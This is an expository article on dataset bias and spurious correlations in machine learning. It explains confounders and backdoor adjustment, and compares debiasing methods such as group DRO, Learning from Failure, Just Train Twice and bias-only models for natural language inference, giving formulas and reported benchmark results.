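# Biased models as stand-ins for dataset confounders, and what happens when the stand-in is inaccurate

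## Dataset bias, confounders and the models used to stand in for them

In machine learning, dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that helps a model predict labels correctly there but misleads it on other data. Debiasing methods try to keep models from relying on such regularities. Many of these methods have no direct information about the source of the bias, so they train a second model meant to learn the bias and little else, and use what it learns in place of that information.

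### Boats on water

If boats are the only objects that appear on water in a set of labelled photographs, a neural network trained on those photographs often learns to recognise the background instead of the object. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with this example. The kind of object is the target, which the model should predict. The background is the bias attribute, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. The statistical link between background and label is a spurious correlation. A boat at sea is a bias-aligned example because the rule "water means boat" classifies it correctly, while a boat on a trailer in a car park is bias-conflicting because the rule misclassifies it.

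Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to recognise the setting, the water would be the relevant feature and the boat the misleading one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, makes this point about birds and their habitats. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that careless sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

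Ordinary training does little to discourage the background rule. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ). If 95 boats in 100 are on water, mistakes on the other five add little to the average loss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured the loss of accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Each image belongs to one of four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and its group label records which. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network trained by ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces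 in which hair colour is correlated with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds network had fitted all four groups of the training set perfectly, so the gap between groups did not appear in its training accuracy.

Group labels allow a direct remedy. Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). By stopping training early, they raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. The gain depended on stopping early; when they trained to convergence with standard settings, group DRO helped far less on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA.

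Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it beside average accuracy on the same datasets. But a high score may not hold when the data within a group changes. When the mix of bird species changed within the smallest Waterbirds groups, most of the methods in that comparison lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, even though the group definitions stayed the same. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is a broader measure, defined as accuracy on any test data in which the link between bias attribute and label has changed. Nam and colleagues, for instance, test on sets that contain every combination of target and bias attribute equally often.

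### The confounder graph

In causal terms, a spurious correlation can come from a confounder, a variable that influences both the input features and the label. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (Patil, Maharana and Bansal, 2023) draws the causal graph for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. The image and the question both feed into M, the features that the model computes from the two together. One arrow runs from M to the answer A, and the confounder C has arrows to both M and A. Some of the association between M and A therefore comes from C, and would exist even if M had no influence on A.

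For the boats, C could be the place where the photographer stood. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let half of the photographs come from the coast and half from inland. On the coast 80% of photographs show a boat, and inland 10% do. Water fills the background in 90% of the coastal photographs and 10% of the inland ones, and within each place the background has no bearing on whether the object is a boat. Ordinary conditioning gives

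P(A | M) = Σ_c P(A | M, c) · P(c | M).

Nine in ten photographs with water are coastal, so the probability of a boat given water is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, compared with 0.17 without water. A classifier trained with ERM will use that difference.

The quantity P(A | do(M)) answers another question: how probable is a boat if somebody sets the background by hand, whatever the place? Setting M cuts the arrow from C to M, and each place then counts in proportion to how common it is overall:

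P(A | do(M)) = Σ_c P(A | M, c) · P(c) = E_c[P(A | M, c)].

This is the backdoor formula, and using it is called backdoor adjustment. In the example, it gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 both with and without water, so the background has no effect. The whole gap between 0.73 and 0.17 is due to the place.

Adjustment can also strengthen an association. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) computed both the ordinary and the adjusted probabilities from the object labels of MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Photographs of toilets seldom include people but do include sinks, and a model that predicts "person" from "toilet" in the ordinary way relies on the sink. When they weighted each kind of surrounding object by its overall frequency, the probability of a person given a toilet rose, while the probability of a sink given a hair dryer fell.

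Whether the formula holds depends on which variables go into it. Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, as *BayesIMP* (2021) states it, requires that no variable in the set be an effect of M, and that the set block every path between M and A that starts with an arrow into M. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) shows that the formula sometimes holds even where the criterion fails. Using the formula also requires estimating P(A | M, c) for every pair of M and c, which can't be done if the training data contain no inland photographs with water in them.

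All of this assumes that C has been recorded. The criterion fails when there is unobserved confounding, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) notes. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021), which is about locating the part of an image that a phrase describes, concludes that adjustment then needs substitutes for the missing variables. Choosing a substitute requires first deciding what the confounder is. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) collects candidates from earlier work, including people's individual habits of moving their facial muscles, for software that reads facial movements, and the tendency of certain objects to occur together, for image classifiers.

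### Confounder, learned shortcut and bias proxy

Papers on debiasing often use one word for three different things. A confounder is part of the process that generated the data. A learned shortcut is an unintended feature that a particular trained model's predictions depend on. A bias proxy is something a researcher computes, such as a model output, a feature vector or an inferred label, to stand in for a confounder or bias attribute that nobody recorded. The Darmstadt survey notes that most machine-learning papers that mention confounders do not mean the causal kind, and that some mean shortcut features. It recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal sense, which is sound advice because any two of the three can fail to match.

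Chest X-rays illustrate the difference between a confounder and a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The hospital system also affects the image through its scanners and processing, so it is a confounder, related to both the features and the label. The network's input contains only traces of the hospital system, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The network can use the token as a shortcut, although the token has no effect on the lungs. Removing it would not remove the confounder, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify where it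 came from.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. They also resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, which meant that hospital no longer predicted the label. The AUC was then 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the pneumonia rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the two figures were 0.899 and 0.641. "Hospital" is a coarse name for the confounder, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there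 was more liberal.

A shortcut can also exist without a confounder. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the drain instead of the collapse. The drain is a consequence of the condition, so there is no common cause to adjust for. In the Darmstadt survey's graph for the waterbirds, the common cause of habitat and label is the bird's own characteristics. Removing that confounder would remove the information the classifier ought to use.

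Conversely, a bias in the data does not always become a shortcut. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with digit and colour matched in 99% of the training images. When the digit was the target, accuracy on unbiased test data was 50.34%, against 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When colour was the target and digit the bias attribute, the figures were 99.97% and 100%, even though the correlation was equally strong. They call the harmless kind of bias benign, and argue that a bias does damage only if the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target.

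A model can rely on a shortcut even when the proxy computed from it identifies no bias-conflicting examples. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model by ERM and uses the training examples it misclassifies, its error set, as a guess at the bias-conflicting ones. JTT stops training the first model early, because a model that has fitted all its training data has an empty error set. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence made no training errors in any group, so its error set would have been empty, but it still relied on the shortcut and misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. A proxy can also miss a bias because its inputs are too limited. A model given only the question cannot represent a bias that depends on how question and image combine, such as the tendency, which Patil and colleagues describe, to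 answer about the most prominent object whatever the question asks.

Wang and colleagues name colour, attributes and scene context as confounders that nobody can observe, and approximate them with a fixed "confounder dictionary" containing the average feature vector of each of the 80 object categories in MS-COCO. They argue that objects are partly visible effects of the hidden confounder, as when a toaster and a refrigerator point to a kitchen. That seems reasonable in this example, but an object could also be a collider, a common effect of the two variables under study, and adjusting for a collider creates a spurious association between them. Wang and colleagues concede that they have not verified the causal role of their entries, and they add a separate filtering step to discard likely colliders. A proxy can be even less accurate if it represents the wrong feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues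 (2022), in *ZIN*, swapped the roles of colour and shape in a coloured-digit dataset, so methods that assume colour is the bias would correct for the wrong feature.

### Why researchers use proxies, and what form they take

Given these gaps, group labels would be preferable wherever they are available, but they are expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues point out that labelling online comments for toxicity research requires annotators to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions. Nam and colleagues add that annotators need a clear understanding of the bias before they start, which often nobody has. Lin and colleagues call group labels "costly or even impossible" to obtain, partly because the spurious features may be unknown in advance. For example, Zech and colleagues' network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error, but only when they went through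 the images by hand did they notice that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colours. A proxy is meant to find such features without anyone having to name them, though some group labels are usually still needed. JTT, for example, needs a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings.

The simplest proxy is a mark on each training example. JTT uses a binary mark for membership in the error set, and it trains the main model (the one to be debiased) on the marked examples several times as often as on the rest. Nam and colleagues use a graded mark. They train the biased model and the main model side by side and weight each example by the biased model's loss divided by the sum of both losses. The weight is close to 1 when the biased model's loss is much higher than the main model's.

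Other methods divide out the probabilities that a bias-only model assigns to every possible label. The bias-only model either sees only the supposed bias features or is too weak to learn more. During training, the method combines its probabilities with the main model's, so the main model gains little by repeating what the bias-only model already predicts. At test time, the main model works alone.

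The proxy can also be a feature vector, a list of numbers that supposedly encodes the bias. Some methods subtract it from the features of the biased model. Others average over many such vectors, as the backdoor formula does over the values of C. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) uses averaging for software that recognizes emotions from photographs of people in their surroundings. It extracts features of the surroundings with a pretrained network, clusters them, and treats the cluster centres as the values of the confounder.

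In all these forms, the main model inherits the proxy's errors. Patil and colleagues write that most debiasing methods for models that combine images and text represent the bias by approximate heuristics, such as shallow features from early in training or unimodal features (those of the image alone or the question alone), and that these "may not be accurate". Their own alternative compresses the features of a biased model and treats what remains as the confounder, but this is also a proxy and may be inaccurate too.

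The harm done by an inaccurate proxy probably depends on how a method uses it. A few stray photographs in an error set may harm the main model very little. A feature vector meant to capture the water that also encodes part of the boat is more worrying, because subtracting it removes some of the information the main model needs. Evaluating any such method therefore means finding out how closely its proxy matches the real confounder or shortcut, and whether the debiased model still does better when the match is poor.

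## Models stopped early or trained to amplify easy patterns

An ordinary network can serve as a biased model if its training stops at the right moment. Networks often fit an easy bias attribute before they fit much else, so bias-conflicting examples are heavily overrepresented among those a half-trained network gets wrong. JTT depends on this, and so does Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a biased model and a main model side by side. Neither method needs group labels on the training data, but Liu and colleagues found that both need them on a validation set to choose good settings, and whoever writes those labels has to know what the bias is. Both methods also assume that the bias is easier to learn than the target.

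### Which biases do harm, and when networks learn them

The first evidence for that assumption is the experiment with coloured digits, where colour misled a network learning digits but digits did almost no harm to a network learning colours. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In 99% of the training images, the object appeared with the visual defect assigned to its kind, such as fog or altered contrast. A network trained on these images to name the object reached 22.72% accuracy on unbiased test data, against 80.00% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the defect, the figures were 98.34% and 99.62%.

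Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a network trained on the biased data does worse on unbiased test data than a network trained without the bias, and benign otherwise. This defines the bias by its result, and they have no separate measure of how easy an attribute is to learn. Calling malignant biases "easier" based on the accuracy figures alone therefore comes close to restating that result.

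The order in which the network learns is better evidence. When the bias was malignant, the training loss on bias-aligned examples fell quickly to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only when the bias-aligned loss was nearly zero. The rise makes sense because, if most red digits are zeros, a network that learns to assign more probability to zero for red digits will have a higher loss on a red seven. When the bias was benign, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues compare this with earlier work on mislabelled data, in which networks fitted the common patterns first and memorised the random labels later.

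The gap between the two losses is therefore widest near the start of training. LfF is designed to keep its biased model in that early state, while JTT stops training its biased model at that point.

### Learning from Failure, step by step

LfF starts with two untrained networks, the biased model and the main model. At every step it draws a small batch of training examples and updates the biased model with a loss that favours easy examples. It then updates the main model on the same batch, with larger weights on the examples that are hard for the biased model.

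Classifiers usually minimise cross entropy, CE = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The biased model instead minimises generalised cross entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross entropy. For larger q, differentiating with respect to the model's parameters θ gives

∂GCE/∂θ = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ,

so each example's usual gradient shrinks by the factor p^q. Take q = 0.7 as an illustration. An example to which the model already gives probability 0.9 keeps 0.93 of its gradient, while an example at 0.1 keeps only 0.20.

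This changes which examples affect training most. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct class has size 1 − p, so ordinary training gives the largest gradients to the worst mistakes. The size is 0.90 at p = 0.1 and 0.10 at p = 0.9. Under GCE, these become 0.18 and 0.09, and the gradient at p = 0.01 is only 0.04, so examples that the model gets badly wrong have almost no effect on its training. A malignant bias makes the bias-aligned examples easy first, so the biased model keeps learning from them and largely ignores the rest.

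The main model minimises ordinary cross entropy, with each example multiplied by the weight

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B is the biased model's loss on the example and CE_D is the main model's. Suppose that the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5, so that CE_D is 0.69. If the biased model gives the true label 0.05, its loss is 3.00 and W is about 0.81. If it gives the true label 0.95, its loss is 0.05 and W is about 0.07. The first example counts nearly twelve times as much as the second. An example that both models find equally hard gets a weight of 0.5, whatever the reason for the difficulty, so a mislabelled photograph can also gain influence.

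Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned examples in the training data and measured accuracy on unbiased test data. They compared LfF with ordinary training and with group DRO, which had access to the bias labels.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned share | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | 95.0% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| | 98.0% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
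| | 99.0% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (objects) | 95.0% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| | 98.0% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| | 99.0% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF beat group DRO in every row without using group labels. This is less surprising given that group DRO targets the worst group, while these figures are averages over all groups. The gains are large but don't eliminate the bias. At 99.5%, LfF still classifies objects correctly less than a third of the time, while a network trained on unbiased data is right 80% of the time.

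LfF needs a biased model that has learned the bias and hardly anything else. When Nam and colleagues trained that model with ordinary cross entropy instead of GCE, the main model scored 49.90% on the digits and 25.15% on the objects at a bias-aligned share of 99%, about the same as with no debiasing. The training curves for the digits suggest that the ordinary network had partly learned the target. It ended up classifying about half of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, while the GCE model stayed close to random guessing on them. The ordinary network's loss therefore no longer separated bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples well.

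The gains were more uneven on photographs with naturally occurring biases. On CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 70.25% to 84.24% for hair colour but only from 62.00% to 66.20% for heavy makeup. Nam and colleagues also collected a dataset of six actions, shown in typical settings in the training images (such as climbing on a rock wall) and in other settings in the test images. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%, but accuracy for throwing rose only from 28.62% to 33.72%.

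### Just Train Twice

JTT needs no special loss and trains its two models one after the other. The early-stopped first model, which Liu and colleagues call the identification model, trains for T epochs (passes through the training data). The final model then trains by ERM on an enlarged dataset that contains every member of the error set E λ times and every other example once, which amounts to minimising

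λ · Σ_(x,y)∈E ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_(x,y)∉E ℓ(x, y; θ).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose much larger values, 100 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

"Early" is a loose term, since the identification model trained for one epoch on CelebA but for 60 on Waterbirds, a much smaller dataset. Other settings also kept the Waterbirds model weak. It shared most of them with the final model, including a learning rate 100 times lower than in ordinary training and a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger. When Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 and dropped on either side. A model makes mistakes of every kind if it stops too soon and too few mistakes if it trains too long.

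| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The ERM baseline on Waterbirds is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported because Liu and colleagues used validation group labels to choose the settings and stopping point of every method they trained for this comparison, including ERM. The group DRO figures are for Sagawa and colleagues' version that adds an adjustment for group size. Averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy somewhat, most of all on CelebA.

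Upweighting hard examples is an older idea than JTT, and Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model judges difficulty. One earlier method minimises the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 64.4% on the worst CelebA group. They also changed JTT to recompute the error set periodically from the final model's own mistakes. Recomputing every 10 epochs cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, and every 20 epochs cut it to 72.1%. Recomputing every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, with no loss of accuracy.

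Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that a model that is being debiased is a poor biased model. As it improves on the bias-conflicting examples, they leave its error set and lose their extra weight, so the model can start relying on the shortcut again. LfF also updates its example weights at every step, but part of each weight comes from a separate network that is not being debiased.

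### Why simple features come first

Liu and colleagues also left open why early-stopped models seem so consistently to pick up the spurious correlation. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved an answer for an idealised case. Every input in their model is a sum,

x = v_c + v_s + ξ,

of a core feature v_c that belongs to the class, a spurious feature v_s that both classes can have, and random noise ξ. All the feature vectors are at right angles to one another. The classifier is a two-layer network that learns two classes by gradient descent on squared error. The theorem also requires the number of examples and the number of hidden units to be somewhat larger than the input dimension d.

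The proof uses an earlier result, by Hu and colleagues, that such a network at first behaves almost like a linear model. During that period, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of training steps and to

- ‖v_c‖² · n_c / n for the core feature,
- ‖v_s‖² · (n_c,s − n_c′,s) / n for the spurious feature.

Here n is the number of training examples, n_c the number in class c, n_c,s the number in class c that have the spurious feature, and n_c′,s the number in the other class that have it. The model therefore learns a spurious feature quickly if the feature is large and occurs almost entirely in one class.

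For example, an invented dataset might have 100 photographs of waterbirds and 100 of landbirds, with 95 of each on the matching background. The share for the core feature, the bird, is 100/200 = 0.5, and the share for the background is (95 − 5)/200 = 0.45. If bird and background have equal magnitude, then, ignoring noise, a waterbird on water gets an output proportional to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. A waterbird on land gets 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, because its background counts towards the other class. Both outputs have the right sign, so neither example would enter an error set. If the background has twice the magnitude of the bird, its term becomes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. The outputs are then 2.3 and −1.3, so the network misclassifies the waterbird on land. Errors reveal the bias-conflicting examples only in the second case, but the size of the output separates them in both.

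A second theorem covers the end of this nearly linear period, after on the order of (d log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The result depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio R, the feature's variability across examples divided by its magnitude. Water looks much the same in most photographs, while birds differ in species, pose and size, so water should have the lower ratio. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are very small, the core feature's contribution on a majority example is at most about √2 · R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features. If R_s is a twentieth of R_c, the bound is about 0.07, on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1.

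By then the spurious feature has brought the loss on most examples close to zero, so the remaining loss does little to make the network learn the core feature. Yang and colleagues argue that the more complex functions it learns later overfit the small minority groups. This is consistent with the behaviour of the Waterbirds network, which made no training errors in any group but still failed on unusual backgrounds in the test set.

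Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, reached a similar result for a network that is not even approximately linear, a small convolutional network with a cubic activation function. Their inputs consist of patches. One patch carries the core feature with strength β_c, another carries the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest are noise. What the network has learned of each feature grows by the rule

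x_(t+1) = x_t + ηA · x_t²,

where the coefficient A increases with the cube of the feature's strength. Because growth depends on the square of what is already there, a modest lead snowballs. If two features both start at 0.1, with ηA equal to 0.1 for one and 0.05 for the other, the first passes 1 after about 92 steps, when the second has reached only 0.18.

From the bounds on A, Deng and colleagues derive a condition for each outcome. If α̂ is the share of training examples that the spurious feature classifies correctly, the network learns the spurious feature first when

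β_c³ < β_s³ · (2α̂ − 1).

The network learns the core feature first when β_c > β_s, even if the groups are unbalanced. At α̂ = 0.95, it learns the spurious feature first if the core feature has less than about 97% of the spurious feature's strength. At α̂ = 0.6, the spurious feature must be at least 1.7 times as strong as the core feature to be learned first. This is close to a formal version of the split between malignant and benign biases, since imbalance alone does not produce a shortcut. When the spurious feature is much stronger, the network at the end of this first stage predicts the spurious label and misclassifies every minority-group example, which is ideal if the goal is a biased model.

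Both theories explain why an early model can stand in for the bias, but neither lets a user know in advance that it will, because real photographs are not sums of perpendicular vectors and nobody can measure β or R for "bird". Yang and colleagues did find the predicted pattern when they trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits. Up to the second epoch, the network's output on the majority group depended almost entirely on colour.

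They also turned the theory into a method, SPARE, which clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs, rather than its errors, after one or two epochs. It then trains while sampling more often from the smaller clusters. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT in the same comparison. On a five-class version of the coloured digits with 99.5% of examples bias-aligned, also in that comparison, worst-group accuracy was 83.0% for SPARE and 74.5% for JTT, but 0.0% for LfF, no better than ordinary training. LfF's success on coloured digits evidently depended on details of the set-up.

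Yang and colleagues used validation group labels to choose the epoch on these benchmarks, although within a range of only one or two epochs. They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad categories with no known spurious correlation, and inspected the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, the clusters separated insects on green leaves from other insects, and the network was classifying many frogs as insects. After resampling, accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. The clusters took longer to form here because the network started from random weights, while the benchmark networks for birds and faces started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

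### A one-epoch model in a 2026 method

Early models still supply bias labels in current work. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, look for a less biased network inside a biased one. Their method, BISE, leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to switch off. It minimises a classification loss that counts bias-conflicting examples more heavily, plus a penalty that grows when an auxiliary classifier can recover the bias label from the network's internal features.

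The main version of BISE uses true bias labels. For data without them, De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second network of the same design for one epoch and use its predicted class as the bias label. On CelebA, an early prediction of "blond" therefore stands in for "woman". An example counts as bias-conflicting when the early prediction disagrees with the true class, which is the same split that JTT makes with its error set.

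With these pseudo-labels, BISE raised accuracy on an unbiased CelebA test set from 76.5% to 87.5%, or to 85.1% without a validation set to select the best mask. True labels gave 89.7%. The 87.5% and 85.1% figures are averages over the three best runs, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy. On digits with coloured backgrounds, the one-epoch predictions closely matched the real colours, and using them in place of true labels lowered accuracy only slightly. When 99.7% of the data was bias-aligned, BISE raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.4% with pseudo-labels and to 90.8% with true ones.

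Accurate labels help little if the original network never learned the target. When 99.9% of the digits matched their background, the original network scored 10.0%, which is chance, and the best subnetwork that BISE found with true labels scored only 15.7%.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested inaccurate labels directly, by replacing the true bias label with a random incorrect one for a varying share of the digits. BISE outperformed the original network at every noise level, though sometimes only slightly. But random errors are probably easier to handle than the mistakes of a one-epoch model, which are likely to fall on particular kinds of image, such as those that are rare or hard for reasons unrelated to the bias.

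## Dividing out the predictions of a bias-only model

LfF and JTT reduce what a biased model has learned to one weight or mark per training example. A bias-only model provides more information because it assigns a probability to every possible label. Under one assumption about the data, dividing by those probabilities removes the bias exactly. Most of the work on this idea dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns text. Its main models are far smaller than today's language models, so the accuracy figures below are dated, but the mathematics doesn't depend on model size.

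### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences by whether the first, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a set of 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The three labels are equally common, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

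The workers' habits created shortcuts. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) note that a quick way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so words like "not" became a sign of contradiction. Sharing many words with the premise became a sign of entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to expose models that rely on this second pattern. Its hypotheses reuse words from their premises but often don't follow from them. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", and "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced".

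Half of the 30,000 HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT-base, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on MNLI. The model scored 84.5% on new MNLI pairs, but on HANS it classified 98.1% of the entailments correctly and only 26.7% of the other pairs.

### Three ways to build a bias-only model

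One way to build a bias-only model is to withhold part of the input. He et al. trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 52.5% accuracy on MNLI, against 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. A classifier can't judge whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so the difference has to come from regularities in how workers wrote the hypotheses.

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can build features for it by hand. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) gave a linear classifier several measures of word overlap: whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, whether they appear there in sequence, what share of them appear, and how close in meaning the words of the two sentences are. A similar model by He and colleagues also had access to negation words. It reached 65.4% on MNLI but failed to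 recognise a single non-entailment in HANS, as expected of a model of the overlap bias.

Both approaches require someone to identify the bias first. The alternative is to show a model the whole input but limit what it can learn. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, did this by limiting the training data. They first added an artificial code for a label to some MNLI hypotheses and tracked BERT's performance during training. Early on, BERT classified nearly every test pair correctly when the code matched the pair's label and incorrectly when it did not. They therefore trained a copy of the main model on just 2,000 random MNLI pairs for three epochs and used this "shallow" model as the bias-only model.

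Utama and colleagues wanted a confident model, so they chose settings that gave 60–70% accuracy on unseen training pairs, with more than 90% of predictions at a confidence above 0.9. Such a model is badly overconfident, which they considered useful for identifying biased examples. They found that an early checkpoint of ordinary training, which might seem a simpler choice, gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one in three of a random guess.

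They also trained ten shallow models with different random seeds to see whether all of them learned the same biases. The models' accuracy was 79–85% on pairs that a simple overlap classifier got right and 56–59% on pairs that it got wrong, so they rely on overlap. But 56–59% is still well above chance, so they have learned something else too. Some of it is hypothesis-only bias, which Utama and colleagues detected in the same way, and some may be the task itself.

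Sanh and colleagues limited the size of the model instead. They trained TinyBERT, with about 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs it had confidently got wrong. In 46% of them TinyBERT had wrongly predicted contradiction, nearly always because the hypothesis contained a negation word. In 51% it had wrongly predicted entailment, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. On HANS it correctly classified 99.8% of the entailments but only 0.4% of the other pairs. The match with known biases is impressive, but confident errors reveal little about which features TinyBERT uses on the pairs it gets right.

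A fourth design does not use a separate bias model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the bias model from the main model's shallow layers and train the two together. They report competitive out-of-distribution results on three language tasks. The theory below applies to a bias-only model that stays fixed while the main model trains, so it does not cover their method directly.

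### The factorisation and its assumption

Suppose that the input X consists of bias features X_B and signal features X_S, whose relation to the label Y stays the same on other data. The aim is to learn P(Y | X_S). Nobody can train on X_S directly, because it is usually impossible to write out a version of a sentence with the bias removed. Clark and colleagues get round this with Bayes' rule. Holding X_S fixed,

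P(Y | X) = P(Y | X_B, X_S) ∝ P(Y | X_S) · P(X_B | Y, X_S),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". Now assume that X_B and X_S are independent given the label. The last factor then becomes P(X_B | Y), and a second use of Bayes' rule turns this into something proportional to P(Y | X_B) / P(Y). The result is

P(Y | X) ∝ P(Y | X_B) · P(Y | X_S) / P(Y).

Ordinary training estimates the left-hand side, and a bias-only model estimates P(Y | X_B). Dividing one by the other leaves the part that should carry over to new data:

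P(Y | X_S) ∝ P(Y | X) · P(Y) / P(Y | X_B).

With equally common labels, as in MNLI, P(Y) is a constant and drops out.

The independence assumption is strong because it requires that, among contradictions, the presence of "not" be unrelated to the rest of the pair. Real sentences are unlikely to satisfy it. When a hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it, the reason must be word order or grammar, whereas a hypothesis that shares few words with the premise often fails to follow because it introduces new content. So even among non-entailments, overlap helps predict which signal features are present. He and colleagues make the related point that the bias is in the words' relation to the label, not in the words themselves, and that deleting the words may destroy the meaning.

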